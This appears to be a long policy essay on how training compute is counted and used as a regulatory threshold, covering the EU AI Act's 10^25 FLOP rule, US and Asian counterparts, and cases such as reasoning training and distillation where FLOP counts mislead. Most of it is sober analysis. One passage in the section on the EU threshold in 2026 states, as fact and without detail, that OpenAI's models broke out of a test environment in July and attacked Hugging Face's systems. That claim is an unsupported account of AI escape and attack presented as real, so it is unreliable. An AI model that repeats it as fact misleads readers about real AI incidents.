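Companies can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and research that only taught their engineers something. They can also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during fine-tuning, and of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. Recomputation to save memory doesn't count either, so it does not raise the legal count from the engineers' 6 operations per parameter per token to 8.

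A made-up project shows how much the rules matter:

| Use of compute | FLOP | Counts towards the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations | 0.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

An engineer using 6ND for pre-training would report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an economist who wanted the cost of development would count all 1.4 × 10^25. The legal total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company published its synthetic data, the total would fall to 8.8 × 10^24, because the Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can access. The exclusion is practical because regulators may be unable to tell such data from other public text, but a literal reading would let this company avoid the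 presumption without changing the model.

Erben and colleagues would have counted compute differently from the Commission in some cases. They preferred to exclude synthetic data, although they acknowledged that a recital of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lists it. They also differed on models built from other models. If a company combines ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would add the figures up to get 2 × 10^25, which triggers the presumption. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 2 × 10^24, because they doubted that combining models creates new abilities.

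The Commission lets companies choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and still be over the 10^25 threshold, with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25.

### The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models

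The Act also has lighter duties for general-purpose models that are not at the frontier. Companies must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models by the wide range of tasks they can do, which is hard to check, so the Commission again used compute as an indicator. It looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text.

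The Commission set this number by looking at eight models with roughly a billion parameters, the minimum size mentioned in a recital. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had used a different threshold, which the Commission changed after deciding that some of its original examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

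Training compute corresponds poorly to model size among the eight models. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute and was the only one below 10^23 FLOP. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, exceeded 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than 800 times what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Under that rule, a 10^23 FLOP model would have about 29 billion parameters. The Commission's figure therefore depends on developers continuing to train small models on very large numbers of tokens.

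The compute threshold is only an initial indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

The Commission also defines "training compute" more narrowly for ordinary general-purpose models. It counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes compute used to generate private synthetic data. The project in the table has 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP by this definition and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP by the one for systemic risk.

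### Modified models and the one-third rule

The Commission considers a company that adapts someone else's model to be the provider of a new model if the changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

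The Commission chose a relative rule because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would affect people who modify large models more than those who make the same change to small ones. The drawback is that a company can use a lot of compute to modify one of the largest models and still stay below the relative limit. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without reaching a third of the original compute. A new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

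A third of the original training compute is also a high threshold for a modification. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the post-training that improved DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took about 20% of its compute budget. That is a quarter of the compute used before that stage, so an outside company could have done the same work without becoming a provider. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies from paperwork, but it is poor at detecting dangerous new skills because adding one can take very little extra training.

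### Thresholds outside the EU

| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the company can rebut the presumption | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
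| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | Advanced technology and potentially serious effects on people | In force since January 2026 |

President Biden's order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, their safety test results and their measures to protect models from theft. Its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. The drafters evidently thought the same amount of compute was more dangerous with some kinds of data than others.

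SB 53 kept the order's general threshold and wording, so California counts integer (whole-number) operations, which the EU's Act, read literally, would not. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the EU's first requests for information from AI companies, notes that SB 53 also counts later retraining toward the total. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

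New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used the cost of compute as its additional test. The state later replaced this with a revenue test like California's. South Korea has no revenue test for its safety duties, although it uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

Because the EU threshold is a tenth of the others, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B exceed only the EU threshold, while Grok 4 exceeds all of them.

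### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither number comes from a published calculation of risk. The European Commission says that 10^25 FLOP was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, and that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros. That cost estimate is about right. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training time Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million, or $16 million per 10^25 FLOP.

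Erben and colleagues are also tentative, writing that lawmakers "likely" set the threshold to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. The timing fits, because negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was twice the threshold.

The American threshold came slightly earlier, in October 2023. The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26, which was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The figure was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so it would have applied to the next generation of models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act then made this temporary threshold permanent, although some models had already passed it by 2025.

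The EU set its compute threshold to cover existing frontier models, while the United States set its threshold to cover models that did not yet exist.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper that compute is the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. It can be known early, outsiders can check it, and it is hard to reduce without making the model less capable. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a compute threshold mostly leaves small companies alone. But Heim and Koessler thought regulators should use compute only as a first filter, and then look at what the model can do before deciding which precautions a company must take.

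The EU uses its training-compute threshold mainly to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A company whose model crosses the threshold must assess the model's risks, and the assessment determines which safeguards are needed. But some duties, such as cybersecurity and incident reporting, apply whatever the assessment finds.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed number to be useful. Small models keep outperforming older, larger ones, helped by better data, fine-tuning and tools that the compute count leaves out. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. She suggested that if governments use compute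 at all, the threshold should move with the models released each year and be part of an index that includes other measures of risk.

Hooker's objection is strongest against the idea that models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's argument does not depend on that idea, because they treat the threshold as a filter, which can let through some harmless models if a later check removes them. But few dangerous models can fall below the threshold, since nobody will examine those unless the regulator finds them another way. Hooker's examples of small models that overtake large ones are therefore more worrying if a specialised model trained with little compute is the first to do something dangerous than if small models are only catching up with abilities that regulators have already examined in larger ones.

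In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only large and expensive models and could have missed smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The *California Report*, written by experts he then asked for advice, sorted possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the model's cost, its performance and its effects after release. The report found compute the most attractive measure of cost but advised lawmakers to combine it with other metrics for most purposes.

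SB 53 combines compute with the developer's revenue, which is a surprising choice because the *California Report* considered general thresholds based on the developer mostly undesirable. A revenue test sensibly protects small companies from costs they might struggle to pay, but it doesn't measure whether their models are dangerous.

### Whether to raise or lower the line

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim co-wrote the study, so it develops his earlier argument rather than testing it independently.

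Researchers have given reasons both to lower and to raise the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capabilities. Social adaptation is a reason to raise it, because an ability that is dangerous when it first appears may become less so once people have built defences, sometimes with the help of other AI models. Limited staff is another reason to raise it, since a regulator can properly evaluate only so many models.

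These reasons can lead to very different thresholds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold in 2023. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a regulator who wanted to cover the same capabilities in 2026 would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues report that training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator who wanted to keep up with the largest models would have to raise the threshold to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. The two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 1,700, even though both regulators accept the same measurements.

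They disagree because they want the threshold to find different things:

| What the threshold should find | Where this aim appears | How the threshold should move |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a given capability | Compute as a "proxy for capabilities" | Down as algorithms improve |
| Models that pose a given risk | "Systemic risk" in the AI Act | Down as algorithms improve, up as society adapts |
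| Models at the frontier | The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities | Up as the largest training runs grow |
| Developers with large resources | Revenue tests in California and New York | Up as compute gets cheaper |
| As many models as staff can examine | The advice of Erben and colleagues | Up as models multiply, down if the regulator hires |

The AI Act mixes several of these aims. In the European Parliament research note *AI Act* (2025), Tristan Marcelin describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by rank, so a model has them only if it matches the best models. Because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to these capabilities, an old model can lose its systemic risk under the Act when better ones appear, even if it can still do as much harm as before.

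Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold is easier to defend as law than as safety policy. Raising it is clearly right if the aim is to identify frontier models. If the aim is to prevent harm, the case for raising it depends on whether society has adapted to earlier frontier models, which the study does not measure. Erben and colleagues concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood.

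They also considered what to do when a once-rare ability spreads to models trained with less compute. They would use other rules first and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many older models. This is sensible if those other rules exist. The Commission could designate the models instead, but it would have to find them one at a time.

A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs will use ten times as much in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They prefer a permanent expert body to occasional committees because its staff would gain knowledge over time and could react to sudden advances. Companies would be less certain about future thresholds, but the regulator could reduce this problem by publishing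 the range it expects them to fall in.

They also discuss tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Using the estimate for Grok 4, this would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold they mainly recommend. The threshold would move automatically, but companies might time their announcements to influence it.

They describe two ways the whole approach could fail. Algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow, or developers might stop enlarging their base models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute. In the second case no threshold would work, because a much more capable model would have used almost the same training compute as the old one. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although DeepSeek's heavy use of post-training had surprised them.

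### The EU threshold in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold as of early December 2026. In July 2025, experts who helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher one, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that EU governments had also urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

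The EU amended the AI Act that summer through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the systemic-risk duties for the largest general-purpose models continued to apply as planned.

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, well above the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. There are probably many more now, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

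Stan puts the staff of the EU unit that enforces these rules at 36, or about one person for each model on Epoch's 2025 list. That supports the argument for a higher threshold, although a threshold chosen to suit today's staff would be based more on the Commission's budget than on AI. The staffing figure equally supports hiring more people, which the code's drafters also asked for.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first requests on 24 August. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk.

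The requests followed a summer in which AI models escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Huxiu argues that the Act may not cover such cases, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If so, a company could train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and owe no duties while testing it.

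The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. They require an estimate of training compute, and sometimes a notification, before training starts, and they treat the model's lifecycle as beginning with the main pre-training run. They also count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service the company sells. But a model that a company only tests may still fall outside the Act, however much compute was used to train it.

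## Cases in which the same count misleads different fields

An accurate FLOP count can still mislead people who use it to estimate something else, if one changes without the other. Engineers, economists and regulators use the count to estimate different things, so a new way of building models may make it misleading for some of them but not others.

### Large gains from a little reasoning training

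After pre-training, developers now train many models to work through problems step by step. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI, writing jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had this extra training and was run at its "high" setting, which lets it reason longest.

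| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

They think the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They argue that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training instead. This is consistent with the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which 10% more compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by less than 2%.

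The comparison rests on guesses because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or published the compute for either model. Part of the gains also comes from the extra inference compute o1 uses to produce longer reasoning. DeepSeek has published more about R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only by reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. Epoch estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

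An engineer who predicted o1's scores from its FLOP count would have guessed far too low. This error doesn't contradict the scaling law, which predicts loss on ordinary text, because reasoning training has a different objective. A forecaster who looks only at physical compute would expect new abilities later than they arrive. Using effective compute helps, but the forecaster must avoid counting reasoning training twice, because measures of algorithmic progress based on benchmark scores already include it.

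The count misleads economists less here, because the small rise in FLOP reflects the low cost of the extra training. For a regulator, the extra training would raise a model's total from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to at most 3.3 × 10^25, which is on the same side of every threshold, although the model's abilities might now match those of a much larger one.

The compute used in reasoning training is also harder to count. The model has to generate answers before it can learn from them, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a 32-billion-parameter model for which generating the answers took about four times as much compute as learning from them. Applying 6ND only to the learning would give about a fifth of the total. Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so learning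 was about 0.2% of the total.

Epoch reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, if reasoning training started at a tenth of pre-training compute, it would overtake pre-training in four to seven months. Reasoning training cannot keep growing this fast, because developers would run out of chips. As it makes up more of the total, the FLOP count will reflect it better, but two models with the same count could still have very different mixes of pre-training and reasoning training.

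### A stronger model with a smaller count

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute to train, though the exact figures are uncertain. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI concentrating on scaling up post-training and applying it to a smaller model.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25, which would be a quarter as much, but it was the better model. OpenAI reported GPQA Diamond scores of about 71% for GPT-4.5 and 86% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

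tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. Meta had released these models within eight months and presumably trained them in similar ways. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted. An engineer would go wrong only by applying the trend to GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained differently.

Forecasters who followed OpenAI's releases had more reason to be confused. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept up its hundredfold increases. It used less, and the drop seemed to support headlines saying that scaling was dead. But the largest known training runs were still growing, since xAI had released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5 with probably ten times its training compute.

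For an economist, GPT-4.5 was an expensive piece of capital. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The higher price probably reflects the model's size, because a larger model performs more operations per token. Yet Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. An economist who judged the quality of capital by its production cost would rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

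Both models are above the EU threshold, so it makes no difference there which one used more training compute. But on these estimates, only GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who used that threshold to decide which of the two needed a closer look would pick the weaker one.

### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more inference compute, either to reason for longer before answering or to make several attempts and choose among them. At about 2N FLOP per token, an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as much compute, but the training count stays the same.

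*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that accuracy often rises by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in either training or inference compute, so one can partly replace the other. Researchers have measured this trade-off in board games such as Hex. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that smaller models can beat larger ones on hard reasoning tasks if they use inference compute well, but warns that the gains depend on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

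The amount of training compute that inference compute can replace varies a great deal. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference compute helps more than extra training if the task is easy enough and a good reward model can pick the best answer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) tested small models trained to imitate a reasoning model. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long. They did better on open-ended reasoning problems, where they matched or came close to the best accuracy available for the compute.

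An example adapted from *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* shows why checking matters. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting one yes-or-no question right and a 40% chance of getting another right, for an average score of 50%. If it answers each question ten times and takes a majority vote, its expected score stays at 50%, because voting helps with one question exactly as much as it hurts with the other. If something can reliably recognise a correct answer, ten attempts raise the expected score to 99.7%, although both methods use the same tenfold increase in compute for the answers.

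**Costs and labour.** Training is a one-off cost, but a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Ignoring attention, total compute over a model's life is

6ND + 2NT

where D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens the model processes in use. Inference overtakes training when T reaches 3D. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. At a billion answers a day, it would take 47 days with 1,000 tokens per answer and less than five days with 10,000. The bill for inference might overtake the bill for training even sooner, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they run models than when they train them.

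Longer answers also affect how far AI can replace labour. If each task takes ten times as much compute, the same chips can run only a tenth as many AI workers. In the simplified version of Restrepo's model, the long-run wage is proportional to the compute needed to do a worker's job, so wages would be ten times as high as if short answers were good enough. An economist who knew only the training count would miss both effects, and so would a forecaster who treated the date of the first sufficient training run as the date when AI workers become plentiful.

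**Combining the two counts.** The weighted sum of logarithms proposed in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* follows from this trade-off. Its weights, a for training and b for inference, determine how much of one can replace the other. Take two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Inference compute per answer | 10^14 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP |
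| Score with a = 1, b = 0.25 | 29.5 | 29 |
| Score with a = 1, b = 0.5 | 33 | 33 |
| Score with a = 1, b = 1 | 40 | 41 |

Model A can score higher, the same or lower depending on b, and the evidence above suggests that b differs between tasks. The score also keeps rising with inference compute after the answers stop improving, which happens with majority voting.

It is unclear which inference compute a measure combining training and inference compute should include. Elsewhere in the paper, inference compute means the total over all the tasks a model performs. Including that total would give a popular model a higher score than an identical one with few users. This might suit a regulator interested in how widely a model could cause harm, but not an engineer interested in its ability. Compute per answer is a better guide to ability, but users can often change it. A regulator could use the largest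 amount per answer that the developer offers, although the developer may not have decided this before training. The combined measure would therefore be more informative than training compute but less useful as an early warning.

Erben and colleagues exclude the compute that customers use to run a model from the legal count, because a threshold for developers should cover what developers do. They would include compute used for the same techniques if a developer applied them during training. This distinction makes sense for assigning duties but does not help a regulator estimate what a model can do in practice. Tools create a similar problem because they can make a model more capable without any more training. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to tools and databases.

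### Computation in a teacher model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". For each token, the teacher can supply probabilities for every possible next token, which are more informative than the single token that came next. Epoch cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

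Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on another 10 trillion tokens, and the teacher supplies probabilities for all of them. The company can count the compute in three ways:

| Use of compute | FLOP | Student's run only | EU rule | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher (6ND) | 3.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
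| Producing the teacher's outputs (2ND) | 1.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the student (6ND) | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 | 4.18 × 10^25 |

The EU rule counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, because those outputs contribute to the student's capabilities, but it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Here, generating the outputs takes more than five times as much compute as training the student. An engineer who counted only the student's training compute (6ND) would probably underestimate how well the student performs.

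If the student matched its teacher, a forecaster might conclude that the compute needed to train a model that good had fallen by a factor of about 17. That would be roughly right for a developer who already had the teacher, but wrong for the first developer to reach that level, who would have had to train the teacher.

An economist has to decide how to divide the teacher's compute among its students. If the company used the teacher for ten students, counting all of the teacher's compute toward each one would give a total of 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while the actual total is about 1.5 × 10^26.

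Synthetic data raises the same question, since generating it requires running another model. Epoch estimates that generating the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, and describes this ratio as unusually high. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce a teacher model's probabilities, because they form part of training a particular student, but not the compute for synthetic text, which other developers can reuse. The EU rule counts the compute for both the probabilities and private synthetic text.

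For a regulator, the EU total is a better guide to the student's capabilities than 6ND, if the company can calculate it. That may be difficult if another company owns the teacher. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models what people prefer, contains answers from 17 models. Erben and colleagues point out that many of these models' owners do not disclose how much compute they use. A developer's own chip records would not include any of that compute.

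### The experiments behind the final run

The earlier estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 is based on spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

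To get these figures, Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total spending in 2024 with its own estimates of what it cost to train the models released between April 2024 and March 2025. It excluded preparatory runs from the final training runs. The two periods do not quite match, and some of the 2024 research must have been for later models. The 10% share therefore describes the company's spending and shouldn't be used to work out the development cost of any one model.

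Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to experiments rather than training runs or inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports a similar pattern at other AI companies. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

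Economists who study research need a total that includes experiments, because experiments are an input to new ideas. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP for its final training run in each of two years, while experiments grow from half of its research and development compute to 90%. Its total then rises from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Someone who looked only at the final runs would see no increase and might conclude that researchers had become much more productive, when they had used five times as much compute.

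The final run is still useful for estimating what it would cost a competitor to copy the result, because, as Epoch notes, a company that learns what worked can avoid most of the exploration. The total, which includes that exploration, is a better estimate of the cost of discovering what worked.

A forecaster could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a company spends its whole budget on one run. At the earlier estimate of $16 million per 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion would pay for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but training GPT-4.5 probably took less than a tenth of that.

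Engineers can leave out the compute used for experiments when they predict a model's loss, because only the final run changes the model's parameters. The same reasoning supports the EU's decision to exclude experiments if the aim is to estimate what a model can do. A regulator interested in a company's resources would need the total compute, including experiments, or another measure of those resources, such as revenue.

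### Three years of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress changes what a given FLOP count means even if the developer counts everything correctly. Suppose a developer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain benchmark score today. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of g each year, the requirement after three years is 10^25/g^3. Earlier estimates put g between 2 and 6 or higher, so 3 and 6 are both plausible:

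| Years later | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the two estimates differ by a factor of eight, which makes it harder for an engineer to compare an old model with a new one.

A long-range forecaster can tolerate the difference more easily. Crox estimates that the effective compute of the largest runs grew 10.7-fold a year, so a factor of eight equals less than a year's growth. But if the disagreement about g continues, the gap doubles every year.

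An economist also has to allow for cheaper chips. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. With that included, a result that costs $16 million today would cost about $240,000 in three years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and $30,000 at the faster one. Today's training cost is therefore a poor guide to who can afford the same capability later.

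For the regulator, both results are far below 10^25 FLOP, but only the one at 3.7 × 10^23 is above the Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. Epoch argues that regulators could account for better pre-training methods by updating their thresholds periodically. It doubts this would be enough when developers are also changing which parts of the process contribute most to a model's capabilities, as they have with reasoning training and distillation.

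### Errors by field

The table shows the mistake each field could make by relying on the training count alone, or why the count still works for it.

| Case | What happens to the count | Engineer | Forecaster | Economist | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Rises by less than 10% for o1 | Underestimates benchmark scores | Expects new abilities too late | Gets the added training cost about right | Underestimates capability |
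| GPT-5 after GPT-4.5 | Probably falls by about three quarters | Goes wrong if one trend has to fit both models | May think that scaling has stopped | Ranks the models in the wrong order | Picks the weaker model at 10^26, but covers both at 10^25 |
| More inference compute | Does not change | Underestimates scores when the model thinks for longer | Overestimates how many AI workers the chips can run | Misses running costs and effects on wages | Underestimates what the model can do in use |
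| Distillation and synthetic data | Ranges from 1.8 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^25 in the example | Underestimates the student | Underestimates the cost of getting there first | Misses the teacher's cost or counts it several times | Does better with the EU total, if the company can calculate it |
| Experiments | Leaves them out | Can still predict loss | Expects too large a run if the whole budget goes into it | Underestimates research input | Can still estimate capability, but not the company's resources |
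| Three years of algorithmic progress | Falls by a factor of 27 to 216 for the same result | Cannot compare old and new models directly | Can be off by up to a year after three years | Overestimates the later cost | Misses equally capable new models |

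## The case that the shared count made joint reasoning possible

Every field makes its own mistakes with training compute, but they might still reason better together with the count than they could without it. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Results from one field reached the others.
2. They travelled as FLOP counts.
3. They changed conclusions in the fields that received them.
4. No other quantity would have worked as well.

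It needs all four. If results had travelled in some other form, for example, FLOP would deserve no credit for them.

### One database, several fields

Much of the exchange among engineers, economists and regulators relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database had training-compute figures for about 450 models when *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used it. A model qualifies if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a record on a benchmark or was clearly important historically. Anyone can download Epoch AI's datasets.

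Forecasters used Epoch's figures to check earlier predictions. Crox compared Epoch's trends with Davidson's model, and Hadshar compared them with the superforecasters' answers. In its 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI warned that an OpenAI study had overstated the growth of training compute and that the trend may already have been breaking when the study came out.

The advice to the EU depends even more on Epoch's data. Erben and colleagues used it to measure how fast training compute grows, to relate compute to loss, to compare the two ways of estimating a run's compute, and to predict how many models would cross the EU threshold. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, the work of its expert pool informed the guidelines that the Commission now bases enforcement on.

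Growth economics has a weaker link to the database. Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra, and it was in FLOP, but it came from estimates about brains and evolution rather than measured training runs. Other results arrived in different units. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in points on a capability index, and Restrepo's model does not need a training count. Results did pass between the fields, but they took the form of FLOP counts mainly among engineers, forecasters and regulators.

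### How many models the law would cover

Kumar and Manning's forecast is the best example of a result that takes on a different meaning when another field uses it. They used trends in spending and chip production to estimate how many models regulators would have to deal with by 2028.

Kumar and Manning started with the growth of all compute used for AI. Epoch's data showed training compute growing 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implied that compute for AI would grow 3.4-fold a year, because there would be more chips, each more efficient, and developers would use a larger share of them. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1, and acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

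Next, they assumed that developers would spend 40% of the compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. To divide it among models, they relied on a regularity in Epoch's data. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest take about 90% of all training compute, models in the next tenfold band take about 9%, and so on. They assumed that the largest run alone would take between 5% and 50%. Their program fills each band with models of random sizes until the band's compute runs out. They ran it 1,000 times with varied inputs and got these medians, with 90% ranges in brackets:

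| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
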